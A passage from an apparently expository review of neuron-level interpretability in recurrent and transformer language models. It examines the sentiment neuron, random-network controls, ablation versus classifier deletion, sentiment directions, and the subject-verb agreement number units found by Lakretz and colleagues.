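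If `k` of `B` random networks score at least as well as the trained one, the p-value is `(k + 1)/(B + 1)`, so 20 random networks are enough to reach 1/21, or about 0.048, if none of them scores as well. For the sentiment neuron, the fair comparison would be with the best of the 4,096 units in each untrained network, because the published unit was also chosen by a search.

Most recent work of this kind examines sparse autoencoders, networks that represent a model's activity using a few features at a time from a large learned dictionary. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues fitted sparse autoencoders to trained transformers and to transformers with random weights. They sampled 100 features from each autoencoder, had a language model describe each feature, and measured how well the description predicted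 where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random transformers scored about as well as those from the trained ones.

However, features from random transformers tended to respond to one or a few specific tokens (words or pieces of words) at every depth, whereas features in later layers of trained transformers responded to a wider range. The scores also separated trained from random networks better in small transformers than in large ones. The famous recurrent networks were small by current standards, so the similarity in scores may not hold for them.

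*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, reports a similar result. Autoencoders trained on an ordinary model clearly beat those trained on a random model on most tests that used labelled properties, but their automatic interpretability scores were only slightly higher.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) left the model unchanged and randomised the dictionary instead, keeping parts of the autoencoder at or near their random starting values during training. The interpretability score fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. A description can therefore fit a feature well even if training did little to form that feature.

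For recurrent networks, this control would matter most for units with short memories. An untrained network could contain a unit that responds to the word "a" wherever it appears, because even random input weights produce a different response to "a" than to other words. But an untrained network almost certainly could not contain a quotation cell. Karpathy and colleagues started all their weights between −0.08 and 0.08, which puts every forget gate close to 0.5. A stored value would halve with each character and shrink to about a thousandth of its original size after ten characters, so only training can explain a cell that holds its value for 230 characters.

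### How to sample and judge units fairly

A claim about typical units needs a random sample of units, but the sample can be small. If none of 60 randomly chosen units is interpretable, we can be fairly confident that the rate is below 5%, because a rate of 5% would produce such a sample less than one time in 20. Researchers can also examine every unit before choosing any. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) contrasts hand-picking with the approach of Mu and Andreas (2020), who observed all the neurons before choosing the meaningful ones. This is still selection, but the reader can know how many units the chosen ones came from.

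Judges should read real lists mixed with random ones, without knowing which is which. How often they report a pattern in the random lists gives a false-alarm rate. At the 14% rate found for BERT, false alarms could account for about 35 of the 40 or so units that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez counted. That rate may not carry over, because judging five short strings is a different task from judging ten sentences. The patterns in the three units that Kementchedjhieva and Lopez printed are also much stronger than a typical false alarm. More than one judge is needed, because the six people who judged BERT's neurons and directions differed in how many patterns they reported, from an average of 0.56 per item to 1.6.

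Researchers should test a unit's description on text they didn't use to write it, preferably from another source. Kementchedjhieva and Lopez took their triggers from the training text, so they could not tell whether a unit followed a general pattern or had memorised particular phrases. Leavitt and Morcos recommend showing where each example falls in the full range of activity. For a quotation cell, that would mean printing ordinary and borderline passages alongside the clearest one.

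The most complete remedy is to publish results for every unit, so that others can draw their own samples and apply their own criteria. The closest proposal in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* is that researchers share the network activity they record. The paper exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. Karpathy's four pictures would be exempt, but the estimate that 5% of cells are interpretable would not.

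## Testing the sentiment neuron with classifiers

The sentiment neuron is the easiest of the famous units to test, because many reviews have sentiment labels to check its predictions against. Its accuracy is too high to be due to chance. But the network might also store sentiment elsewhere, and it might not use this unit much. Researchers mostly investigated both possibilities with separate classifiers that take the network's state as input.

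### How a penalty singled out one unit

Radford and colleagues used a single-layer multiplicative LSTM, a variant in which the current input also changes how the previous hidden state affects the next one. They trained it for one pass through the 82 million Amazon reviews, which took about a month. To classify a new text, they ran it through the trained network, took the 4,096 cell-state values after the last byte, and used tanh to scale each to between −1 and 1. They then gave these values to a logistic regression, which multiplies each by a weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability. They used sentiment labels only to train this classifier.

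With thousands of inputs and few labels, such a classifier can easily fit noise, so researchers add a penalty on large weights. An L1 penalty is proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L2 penalty to the sum of their squares. Radford and colleagues chose L1 because it worked better with very few labelled examples.

The choice affects which units the classifier appears to need. Suppose unit A averages +1 on positive reviews and −1 on negative ones, while 100 weaker units each average +0.1 and −0.1. All 101 units have the same amount of independent noise. Three sets of weights give the same average scores, +2 and −2:

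| Weight on A | Weight on each weak unit | Sum of absolute weights (L1) | Sum of squared weights (L2) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.2 | 20 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 11 | 2 |

The first two classifiers are equally accurate, so the weak units together carry as much information as A. The third is more accurate than either because it averages out more of the noise. An L2 penalty favours the third. A strong L1 penalty favours the first by a wide margin, and the weak units look irrelevant in the resulting classifier.

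An L1 penalty also depends on the choice of axes, unlike an L2 penalty, which stays the same when the axes are rotated. L1 therefore works well when the useful information happens to lie along a few coordinates. Ng's *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (2004) showed that the number of labelled examples needed with L1 grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant inputs. This fits the result reported in OpenAI's announcement post, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), where the L1 classifier needed 11 labelled sentences to match one earlier system that had used 6,920.

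The post says the classifier used "surprisingly few of the learned units", which led the researchers to the neuron. A threshold on that one unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. The difference is 145 of the 25,000 reviews in the standard test set.

The comparison shows that the unit is nearly sufficient for classifying IMDB reviews. Radford and colleagues took this to suggest that almost all the sentiment information in the network was in a single number, but the other units may carry it too. Adding them to the classifier would still gain little if they mostly repeated what the neuron already provides and led to the same mistakes.

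### Overwriting the unit

Radford and colleagues also fixed the neuron's hidden value at −1 or +1 at every step while the network generated reviews, and printed five samples for each setting. The positive samples include "Best hammock ever!" and the negative ones "A waste of time and money." The negative setting gave less consistent results, and one of its samples begins "Great little item."

The paper gives no success rate and prints no samples from the unaltered network for comparison. The five mostly negative samples are still fairly strong evidence that the intervention had an effect, because the training data had over five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews. If an unaltered network wrote positive and negative reviews in a ratio of five to one, five samples would all be negative only about once in 7,800 tries. They would all be positive about 40% of the time, so the five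 positive samples show little on their own.

OpenAI's post called the neuron a "direct dial" for sentiment, which reasonably describes what happens at the extremes. However, a hidden value is an output gate below 1 multiplied by a tanh of magnitude below 1, so it can approach −1 or +1 but never reach them. Holding the unit at −1 or +1 for a whole review shows that it can push the text towards one sentiment, but not how much its ordinary values contribute to ordinary predictions, or whether the network could work without it.

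### Deleting the neuron from the classifier

In *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019), Donnelly and Roegiest tested the claim that the neuron held nearly all the sentiment information. Using the original network's released weights, they trained classifiers on all its units, on all but the sentiment neuron, and on the neuron alone. Three of their four datasets contain short texts: sentences from film reviews (SST and MR) and text from customer reviews of products (CR). The fourth, IMDB, contains full-length film reviews. They made their own training and test splits, so their figures differ slightly from those of Radford and colleagues.

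| Units given to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| Sentiment neuron only | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points, so a classifier doesn't need it. Donnelly and Roegiest even suggested that the neuron hindered classification on SST, where accuracy rose by 0.11 points after its removal. But that rise amounts to about two sentences in the test set, and accuracy fell on the other three datasets.

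The last row also shows that the original claim needs qualifying, because the neuron alone came within 0.82 points of the full classifier on IMDB but fell about 3 points short on each of the short-text datasets. Radford and colleagues had reported the neuron's separate score only on IMDB, which turned out to have the smallest gap of the four datasets.

Donnelly and Roegiest then repeated the deletion for each unit separately on SST and IMDB. The best result on SST was 92.15%, after removing a unit that by itself did only slightly better than guessing. They took this as a sign that some units hinder the classifier. But the gain is about seven more sentences classified correctly, and picking the highest of 4,096 scores could produce a gain that small by chance. Removing several such units together brought no substantial improvement, as we would expect if most of the individual gains were noise.

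### A random hundred

In a more informative test, Donnelly and Roegiest trained a classifier on each of 1,000 random sets of 100 units. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron on SST, and its score of 88.52% fell in the lower tail of theirs. The neuron's presence in some of the sets can't explain this result, because each set had only a 2.4% chance of including it.

This result shows that the neuron is not the only carrier of sentiment. It also rules out the most extreme distributed code, the random sum over 4,096 independent units considered earlier. In that code, 100 randomly chosen units would account for about 2.4% of the variance in sentiment, and a classifier using them would get roughly 55% of reviews right. For a classifier to exceed 88%, the units must carry heavily overlapping information about sentiment.

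The comparison is uneven because one classifier uses 100 values and the other uses one. The neuron is unusual in that matching it took nearly 100 ordinary units. In another test, Donnelly and Roegiest removed units in order of classifier weight, from highest to lowest, and accuracy stayed above the neuron's level until about 100 units were left.

They also trained a classifier on each unit separately and reported that some other units "rival" the sentiment neuron, but they did not print the scores. We therefore can't check whether the sentiment neuron scores well above the rest, as a dedicated unit should. Their plot of classifier weights shows one unit far above the others, but this doesn't rule out rivals, because an L1 penalty may give almost all the weight to one of two units that carry nearly the same signal.

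Donnelly and Roegiest concluded that the neuron does not contain "all or most" of the knowledge needed to detect sentiment. They are right that it doesn't contain all of it, but whether it contains most depends on how we count. Guessing gives about 50% accuracy on SST, and the neuron alone achieves 92% of the full classifier's improvement over guessing. A typical random set of 100 neurons achieves at least as much. The single neuron and the random set can each hold most of the information because the same information can be present in both.

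### Does the unit come back after retraining?

Several separately trained networks have developed a sentiment neuron, which suggests that the first did not arise by luck. In a later version of their paper, Radford and colleagues trained a second network that differed only in how they parameterised its weights. Its best unit, which they chose on separate validation data, scored 92.42% on IMDB. Donnelly and Roegiest also retrained the network and found one strongly predictive unit, and they reported that Nvidia's reproduction had one too. Both units had the opposite sign to the original, but the sign is arbitrary.

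*Large Scale Language Modeling* (Puri, Kirby and colleagues, 2018) describes Nvidia's retraining but gives scores only for the full set of units, which reached 90.1% to 91.2% on SST in five long runs. So the evidence for a strong unit in Nvidia's network comes from Donnelly and Roegiest.

Luck therefore looks like a poor explanation. But all of these networks had the same design and learned from the same reviews, so we can't tell whether a network trained on novels or news would develop such a unit. Radford and colleagues suggested that sentiment may be unusually useful for predicting reviews, and that the LSTM's elementwise gates may favour features that line up with single units.

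### What the final state measures

Donnelly and Roegiest also checked whether the classifier used the whole review. They added "Wonderful" or "Terrible" to the end of each test example, kept the original label, and compared summarising the text by the state after the last byte with summarising it by the average state over all bytes.

| Test set | Added text | Final state | Average state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
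| SST | None | 91.76% | 88.03% |
| SST | "Wonderful" | 52.17% | 89.13% |
| SST | "Terrible" | 72.16% | 89.02% |
| IMDB | None | 92.28% | 92.82% |
| IMDB | One "Wonderful" | 91.16% | 92.87% |
| IMDB | Ten positive words | 50.30% | 89.73% |

One word was enough to ruin the final-state classifier on short sentences, and ten words were enough on long reviews. The classifier that used the average state held up much better. These classifiers used all the units, so the test is more about the network's final state as a whole than about the neuron. The result does fit Radford and colleagues' description of the neuron as a running estimate of *local* sentiment. Predicting text arguably requires a local estimate, because the tone of the last few words is a better guide to the next word than the tone of the opening. But readers may well take "sentiment neuron" to mean a unit that stores the reviewer's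 overall verdict.

### Why deleting a feature is not ablating the network

In every deletion test above, the language model ran with all 4,096 units intact. Donnelly and Roegiest removed the neuron's value only afterwards, from the classifier's input. They then trained a new classifier, which could learn to use the information in the remaining values.

This procedure measures redundancy, but it can't show what the network uses, for two reasons. The first is that the network's own output weights don't readjust when the neuron is removed. If the network also had an unused copy of the neuron, like the quotation unit with zero outgoing weights described earlier, a new classifier could use the copy and lose no accuracy, while the language model would lose the signal.

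The second reason is specific to recurrent networks, where each unit's hidden value feeds into the gates and candidates of all the others at the next step. Over a long review, the sentiment neuron could pass its signal to hundreds of units, whose final values would predict sentiment well. Deleting the neuron after the last byte would leave these copies in place, while ablating it from the first byte would prevent them from forming. The success of random sets of 100 units could therefore mean either that many units represent sentiment independently or that one unit passes its signal to the others.

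Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, criticised the wider practice of ranking neurons with a classifier and then evaluating the ranking with the same classifier. They showed that the information a network encodes differs from the information it uses.

Three separate questions about the neuron each have one answer for an outside classifier and another for the language model.

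| Claim about the neuron | For a classifier reading the state | For the language model's own predictions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| It is sufficient | Nearly on IMDB, about 3 points short on shorter texts | It can steer generated text at extreme values |
| It is necessary | No | Not tested |
| It is the only carrier | No | Not tested |

Neither Radford and colleagues nor Donnelly and Roegiest measured how much worse the network predicts text when the neuron is held at its average value. A simple experiment would hold it there from the first byte of each review and compare the effect with that of doing the same to other units. Predictions might worsen only slightly over all bytes even if the network relied on the neuron, because most bytes merely complete a word. It would be better to measure the effect where sentiment decides the next word, such as after "the film was".

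### Sentiment as a direction in transformers

Researchers have since run this kind of experiment on transformers, though usually on directions instead of units. Each layer of a transformer adds to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. A direction is a fixed weighted combination of that vector's coordinates. To ablate a direction `d` of length 1, we replace each vector `x` with `x − (x·d)d + m d`, where `m` is the average value of `x·d`. If `d` points along one axis, this is the same as fixing one unit at its average value.

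In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) looked for a sentiment direction using template sentences such as "I thought this movie was" followed by a positive or negative adjective. In one method, they swapped the value along a candidate direction between a positive and a negative sentence, and adjusted the direction to make the model's answer change as much as possible.

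They then ablated this direction at every layer and token of Pythia-2.8b, a transformer with 2.8 billion parameters, and asked the model itself for the sentiment of each text. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62% on SST and from 100% to 57% on IMDB, where guessing gives 50%. The baselines are 100% because the researchers kept only examples that the model had classified correctly (and, for SST, only those with a comma). The drop to 62% therefore isn't an estimate for all reviews, but ablating random directions on the same SST examples changed accuracy by less than 1%.

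This is much stronger evidence of use than anything available for the sentiment neuron, since the experiment changed the model's internal state and measured its answers. It doesn't support the claims made about the neuron, because Pythia's sentiment code could lie along one direction and still be spread across every coordinate.

Ablating the direction only at commas reduced accuracy on SST to 82%, nearly half the effect of ablating it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model seems to store the sentiment of a phrase there for later use. OpenAI had noticed something similar in the recurrent network. In "And about 99.8 percent of that got lost in the film", the neuron's value moved towards negative sentiment after "lost" and moved further at the end of the sentence.

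Tigges and colleagues also found that a direction that separates positive from negative text need not be the most influential one. In the smaller Pythia-1.4b, they swapped values along a direction between matched positive and negative phrases from SST. The swap reversed the model's answer in 53.5% of cases for the direction chosen for its influence, 16.8% for one found by an ordinary classifier, and 0.6% for a random direction.

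Individual neurons can still matter for such a direction. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) reports that switching off the two to four highest-ranked neurons in each layer of a transformer sharply reduced the model's score for an emotion, and that switching off as many as 128 per layer reduced it only a little further. A few neurons in every layer make a sparse code rather than a local one. The score measured the model's internal state along an emotion direction, not the text it produced.

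### Newer results, and how the test changes the answer

Two papers from 2026 show how strongly the result depends on how researchers measure the damage. In *Nine Emotion Centroids*, Radwan (2026) wrote roughly 50 short passages for each of nine emotional categories, averaged a model's activity within each category, and took the direction along which the nine averages differed most. Removing this direction reduced accuracy on SST by 5.5 points in Llama-3-8B, 15.8 in Qwen3-1.7B and 37.2 in Qwen3-8B, which fell to 50.5%, no better than guessing. Removing random directions reduced accuracy by less than 1 point on average.

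Radwan measured sentiment with a classifier rather than through the models' own answers. He trained the classifier on unaltered activity, applied it to the altered activity without retraining, and saw losses as large as a complete collapse. Donnelly and Roegiest, who retrained their classifier after the deletion, saw almost no loss. A fixed classifier can fail even if plenty of sentiment information remains, because it relied on the part that was removed.

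In a second experiment by Radwan, adding the direction back during generation shifted the sentiment of the text in Llama and Mistral models but had no detectable effect in Qwen or Gemma models. The largest collapse in the classifier's accuracy occurred in one of the two families where adding the direction had no detectable effect, so a collapse in accuracy may not mean that the model uses the direction when it writes.

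Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, tested whether sentiment can be read from a model and whether the same model uses it. They found eight emotion directions in two small Qwen2.5 models. On tweets, a classifier given only the values along these eight directions predicted sentiment with 88.7% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.7% in the larger. Removing the space spanned by the directions lowered the accuracy of the models' own answers by 9.3 and 9.7 points on tweets, but by only 1.5 and 4.2 points on SST. Removing random spaces of the same dimension lowered accuracy on tweets by less than 1 point.

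The emotion directions also account for more of the model's activity than random ones do, so removing them disturbs the model more. When Khan and colleagues scaled the removal down to match the disturbance from removing random directions, the extra damage on tweets shrank to 2.4 and 1.1 points. On SST it was about 0.6 points and no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

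These effects are far smaller than the drop in Pythia, but differences between the experiments could explain much of the gap. Khan and colleagues intervened at a single layer and did not change the prompt, so later layers could recover sentiment from elsewhere. They also chose their directions to separate emotions, while Tigges and colleagues chose theirs for its effect on the answer. The scaled-down test is also severe. Disturbance grows with the square of the fraction removed, so matching the disturbance from the random spaces meant removing only about 40% of the emotion component in the smaller model and 20% in the larger. The test measures whether these directions matter more than others for a disturbance of the same size, not whether the model can do without them.

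## Removing units inside the network: grammatical agreement

Lakretz and colleagues altered the language model itself, whereas the deletion tests on the sentiment neuron left the model unchanged. They switched off each of their network's 1,300 units in turn and measured how well it still matched verbs to their subjects. Agreement suits this test because the network has to carry one fact, whether the subject is singular or plural, as far as the verb, and a noun in between can have the opposite number.

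### Switching off each of 1,300 units

Lakretz and colleagues tested a network with two layers of 650 units, which another group had trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. They wrote templates for sentences such as "the boy near the car greets" and generated 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. The network read each sentence up to the verb, and its answer counted as correct if it gave the right verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing would score 50%. They then repeated all the tests for each unit in turn, with only that unit fixed at zero.

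Two units, both in the second layer, had exceptional effects. Unit 776 mattered when the subject was plural and unit 988 when it was singular. A dash in the table marks a loss of less than 10%.

| Words between subject and verb | Subject | Other noun | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "near the car" | Plural | Singular | 92.0% | 48.0% | – |
| "near the cars" | Plural | Plural | 99.0% | 78.3% | – |
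| "near the cars" | Singular | Plural | 87.2% | – | 54.2% |
| "near the car" | Singular | Singular | 99.2% | – | – |
| "near the car kindly" | Plural | Singular | 99.2% | 63.7% | – |
| "near the cars kindly" | Singular | Plural | 91.2% | – | 54.0% |
| "near Pat" | Plural | Singular | 68.9% | 39.9% | – |
| "openly and deliberately" | Plural | None | 99.3% | 79.2% | – |
| "openly and deliberately" | Singular | None | 98.7% | – | 82% |

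Removing any other unit did not consistently reduce accuracy to around chance when the two nouns differed in number. With 600 sentences per condition, sampling error alone would make the largest drop among 1,300 units only 5 or 6 percentage points. On the sentences with "near the car" or "near the cars", removing one of these two units lowered accuracy by 44 points, and removing the other lowered it by 33.

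### How the gates hold a number

Lakretz and colleagues worked out how an ideal unit could store a singular subject, then compared that solution with the recorded activity. The table shows their solution for "The boy near the cars greets" and "The boys near the car greet".

| Word read | Forget gate | Input gate | Memory, singular subject | Memory, plural subject |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
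| "boy" or "boys" | 0 | 1 for "boy", 0 for "boys" | −1 | 0 |
| "near" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "the" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| "cars" or "car" | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

At the subject, the forget gate clears the unit's previous value, and the input gate opens only if the subject is singular. The input gate then stays shut, so "cars" can't overwrite the stored value. Just before the verb, the output gate opens and the unit outputs tanh(−1), or about −0.76, for a singular subject and 0 for a plural one. Its outgoing weights to singular verb forms are negative, so a negative output makes those forms more likely.

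Both real units followed this pattern, with the plural unit as a mirror image of the singular one. Their outgoing weights to singular and plural verbs also formed two separate groups, unlike those of two arbitrary units plotted for comparison.

The real units differed from the ideal in that their input gate was still partly open on the word right after the subject. Lakretz and colleagues speculated that this helps with compounds such as "car keys", where the second noun carries the number. The singular unit's memory also fell below −1 before the verb, which implies more than one write, since a single write can add at most 1 in magnitude.

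This account may also explain why, in the ablation table, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 99.0% to 78.3% when both nouns were plural. If the removal only erased the subject's number, the network could use the latest noun instead and still do well on these sentences. In the ideal version, the plural unit holds 0 after a singular subject, so fixing it at zero both removes information and imitates a singular subject. The damage from an ablation can therefore depend on the constant that replaces the unit's value.

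### The unit that controls the gates

The number units' gates have to respond to "boy" but not to "cars", so the network needs some signal of where it is in the sentence. Lakretz and colleagues looked for this signal by counting the grammatical phrases still open at each word. In "Ten really ecstatic cousins of four teachers are quickly laughing", the count rises to 6 at "teachers" and drops to 2 at "are".

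They trained a linear model to predict this count from all the units. Since the count tends to grow with position in the sentence, they chose 4,033 test positions at which the two were unrelated. The model explained 85% of the variance. A small group of units, which the researchers called syntax units, had weights more than three standard deviations from the average.

The activity of one of them, unit 1150, followed a simple pattern, rising between the subject and its verb and dropping sharply right after the verb. This held even when another verb came in between, as in a relative clause, and in sentences with two intervening nouns and two intervening verbs.

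Unit 1150 also had unusually strong connections to the number units. For each number unit, the researchers took the recurrent weights into its forget and input gates, scaled each one by how active its sending unit became, and measured how far unit 1150's scaled weight was from the average.

| Gate that receives the signal | Plural unit 776 | Singular unit 988 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forget gate | +8.1 standard deviations | +11.2 standard deviations |
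| Input gate | −16.2 standard deviations | −7.2 standard deviations |

Among 650 normally distributed weights, the largest would typically be only about 3 standard deviations from the average. The signs of the weights also fit the proposed role. Unit 1150 is positive between subject and verb, so it pushes the forget gates towards 1 and the input gates towards 0, which makes the number units keep their value when new nouns appear. For example, if a gate would otherwise be at 0.5, an extra input of +3 moves it to 0.95 and one of −3 moves it to 0.05. When unit 1150 turns negative after the verb, both effects reverse and the number units can store the number of a new subject.

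The causal evidence for unit 1150 is weaker than for the number units. When the researchers switched off each unit in turn, only two had exceptional effects, and unit 1150 wasn't one of them. Either other units can also set the number units' gates, or those gates work well enough without it. The weights show that unit 1150 strongly influences the number units, but not that the network depends on it.

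Removing all the syntax units together reduced accuracy in sentences with an intervening noun. When this was compared with removing each of 1,000 random groups of the same size, the p-value was 0.024 on a corpus of natural sentences and ranged from below 0.001 to 0.052 on four sets of template sentences. Only one of the five results would remain significant after a standard correction for multiple tests. Apart from unit 1150, the syntax units had no activity that was easy to interpret and no clear connection to the number units. The group therefore seems to help with agreement, although it is not known what most of its units do.

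### Number in the rest of the network

Removing any single unit did little damage when the verb followed the subject directly or after one or two adverbs, as in "the boy most probably greets". The network must therefore have another source of information about grammatical number.

Lakretz and colleagues looked for it by training a linear classifier to predict the subject's number from the activity of every unit except the two number units. They trained the classifier on activity from when the network read the subject, then applied it to activity at later words. All the test sentences had two nouns of opposite number. The score was the area under the curve, which is the probability that the classifier ranks a random plural example above a random singular one. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance, and 0 means every pair is in the wrong order.

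The score stayed fairly high up to the second "the", then fell to about 0 at the second noun. The information about number was still there, since a score of 0 is as informative as a score of 1 with the labels reversed. The rest of the network had switched to encoding the number of the latest noun. Classifiers that used only one of the two number units stayed accurate throughout.

The researchers identified ten of these short-range units in the second layer. Each one encoded the latest noun's number and, like the long-range units, had separate groups of outgoing weights to singular and plural verbs. Removing all ten hurt performance on every easy task more than removing random groups of ten did (p < 0.01, based on 1,000 random groups). Removing all twelve number units had a similarly significant effect. The paper doesn't report how far accuracy fell in either case, so we can't tell how much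 of the easy task depends on these units.

The network thus encodes number redundantly over short distances and in very few units over long ones. The two systems can also conflict. The long-range units almost always held the right number, even in sentences where the network predicted the wrong verb form. Lakretz and colleagues suggested that the short-range units might have outweighed them, but did not test this.

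### What testing every unit does not fix

Unlike Karpathy's four pictures, the agreement study covered all 1,300 units. Two of them, or about 0.15%, had an exceptional effect when removed alone. The researchers identified eleven more by other criteria, ten short-range units and unit 1150, which brings the total to 13, or 1% of the network.

Even a full sweep can miss redundant units, like the duplicated quotation unit described earlier. This one missed all ten short-range units.

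The choice of task is a separate source of selection. To make a verb agree with its subject across another noun, the network has to store just one binary fact for several words: whether the subject is singular or plural. A single gated memory unit seems ideally suited to this. We can't tell from the sweep how many other tasks have a critical unit, or how much these two units contribute to predicting ordinary text.

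Lakretz and colleagues also tested the network on natural sentences with many different agreement structures. The intact network scored 93.9%, and removing the plural unit lowered this to 75.3%, while removing the singular unit lowered it by less than 10%. They saw this as a reason to use carefully constructed sentences, since a mixed test can hide a real mechanism. That is fair if the aim is to find the mechanism, but the small drop also means that the singular unit matters much less in ordinary text than the fall from 87.2% to 54.2% suggests. If removing the unit lowered accuracy by 33 points on singular subjects followed by a plural noun and had no effect elsewhere, the average loss would stay under 10 points as long as such sentences made up less than about 30% of the test.

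Chien and colleagues, who mapped how long each unit retains earlier text, ran a preliminary ablation on ordinary word prediction in the same network. They removed either nine units that seemed to control others or ten that seemed to integrate long contexts, and compared the effect with that of removing the same number of random units from the same layer. They concluded that both groups played a non-trivial role.

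### Twenty Italian networks

The number units could have been an accident of one training run. The English paper mentions in a footnote that its key findings held in networks with other random starting points and settings. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (Lakretz, Hupkes and colleagues, 2020) tested this much more fully in Italian, using an existing network with the same layout and 19 more trained on the same text, which differed only in their random starting weights.

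In each network they again removed the units one at a time. They then ranked the units by how much damage each removal caused, and removed the top one, the top two, and so on up to ten. For plural subjects followed by a singular noun, accuracy fell to chance after fewer than four removals in all 20 networks, and the average was two.

The Italian code was a little less local than the English one. Removing a single unit did not reduce accuracy to chance in any of the 20 networks. In the existing network, removing the top unit, 815, lowered accuracy on these sentences from 94% to 75%, but only from 98% to 95% on sentences with a singular subject followed by a plural noun. The code is sparse, and one unit contributes more than the others. The second-ranked unit encoded plural number less robustly, and the third did not maintain it across a nested clause.

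In 19 of the 20 networks, the gates and memory behaved as they had in English. The input gate opened at the subject, and the forget gate then stayed high until the verb. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation. If we treat the 20 networks as a random sample of training runs, the 95% confidence interval for the share with this behaviour is about 75% to nearly 100%. But the networks shared one design and one training text, so the result is only weak evidence about other architectures.

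In seven of the 19, the top unit held positive values for one grammatical number and negative values for the other. In the other 12, it responded to plural subjects and stayed near zero for singular ones. A way of storing number therefore recurs, rather than a particular unit with a fixed meaning.

With more removals, average accuracy on plural subjects fell to about 10%, far below chance. The networks were choosing the singular verb almost every time, so singular seems to be their default, and most of the stored number information seems to be for plurals. Jumelet, Zuidema and Hupkes (2019), in *Analysing Neural Language Models*, had already found strong default reasoning in the English network. They used a method that splits a prediction into the parts due to syntactic cues, semantic heuristics and the model's biases.

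Because the network defaults to the singular, its accuracy on plural subjects can fall to chance (50%) while it still has some information about number. As the plural signal weakens, that accuracy falls from nearly 100% towards 0%, passing 50% on the way. A network that got half the plural sentences and almost all the singular ones right would still average about 75%.

The researchers repeated the procedure for grammatical gender, in which Italian adjectives agree with the subject. When a noun of the opposite gender came between the subject and the adjective, average accuracy dropped sharply after one unit was removed and was close to chance after three, at 56% and 52% in the two conditions. Gender had no comparable default. The top gender unit in the existing network was a different one, unit 1100, whose outgoing weights separated masculine from feminine adjectives.

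### A prediction about nested clauses

If so few units carry number over a distance, the network might be unable to carry two numbers at once. Lakretz and colleagues used this idea to predict how the network would handle sentences such as "The son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids…". The network has to keep the number of "son" until "avoids", and in between it has to keep the number of "girl" past "fathers" until "loves". Because "son" would already occupy the long-range units, the network should fail on "loves" but succeed on "avoids", even though "avoids" is further from its subject.

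They compared four constructions, with 4,096 sentences for each:

| Construction | Example | Prediction for the embedded verb |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One after the other, short | "The son says that the boy loves" | Good |
| One after the other, long | "The son says that the friend next to the boy knows" | Good |
| Nested, short | "The son that the boy observes avoids" | None, since short-range units might help |
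| Nested, long | "The son that the girl near the fathers loves avoids" | Poor |

The results matched. The network made almost no errors when the two dependencies came one after the other, and it did better than chance on the main verbs of nested sentences. In the long nested sentences, it did worse than chance on the embedded verb when the two subjects differed in number. In the short nested sentences, it made many errors on the embedded verb but stayed above chance.

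The unnested sentences are a good control because, up to the embedded verb, each differs from its nested counterpart by only one word, so vocabulary and distance can't explain the failure. The network chose the wrong form in most cases, whereas an overloaded network might have guessed at random. Lakretz and colleagues attribute these errors to the stored number of the main subject.

They also tested 61 Italian speakers, who had to detect agreement violations in the same constructions. When the subjects differed in number, people, like the network, had more trouble with the embedded verb than with the main one. But people stayed slightly above chance in the long nested sentences, and lengthening the embedded dependency did not significantly increase the effect of mismatched subjects. The network's mechanism is therefore at most a partial model of how people handle these sentences.

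### Several nouns in one unit

The prediction assumed that a unit can hold only one grammatical number at a time. In *Can RNNs Learn Recursive Nested Subject-Verb Agreements?*, Lakretz, Crabbé and colleagues (2021) showed that this isn't always true. They trained small networks on an artificial language with nouns, matching verbs, and filler words that have no number. They could change the rules that generated the sentences to make nesting much more common than in natural text.

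They removed each unit in turn from an LSTM trained on the most deeply nested version. When two filler words separated successive nouns and verbs, removing unit 23 reduced accuracy to around chance or below on several outer verbs at nesting depths from two to five, but only when the noun was singular. In sentences with three nested nouns, this happened for both the middle and outermost verbs. No single removal badly harmed accuracy on the innermost verb, whose noun is the most recent, just as none had harmed accuracy on the easy English sentences.

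Unit 23 stored the grammatical number of all three nouns at once. Its value after the third noun depended mostly on that noun, with smaller shifts for the earlier two. A unit could do this by representing singular as +1 and plural as −1, and dividing its stored value by 3 at each noun before adding the new noun's value. After three nouns it would hold `s₃ + s₂/3 + s₁/9`. If the nouns were singular, singular and plural in that order, it would hold −0.56; if they were plural, singular and plural, it would hold −0.78. All eight combinations give different values, but the differences for the first noun are small and easily lost. Unit 23 did lose the first noun's number when twelve filler words separated the nouns and verbs of a two-noun sentence.

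A network with few long-range units isn't necessarily limited to one long dependency, because training on heavily nested text can teach a single unit to track several. The Italian network's limit is probably also due to how rare long nested dependencies are in ordinary writing.

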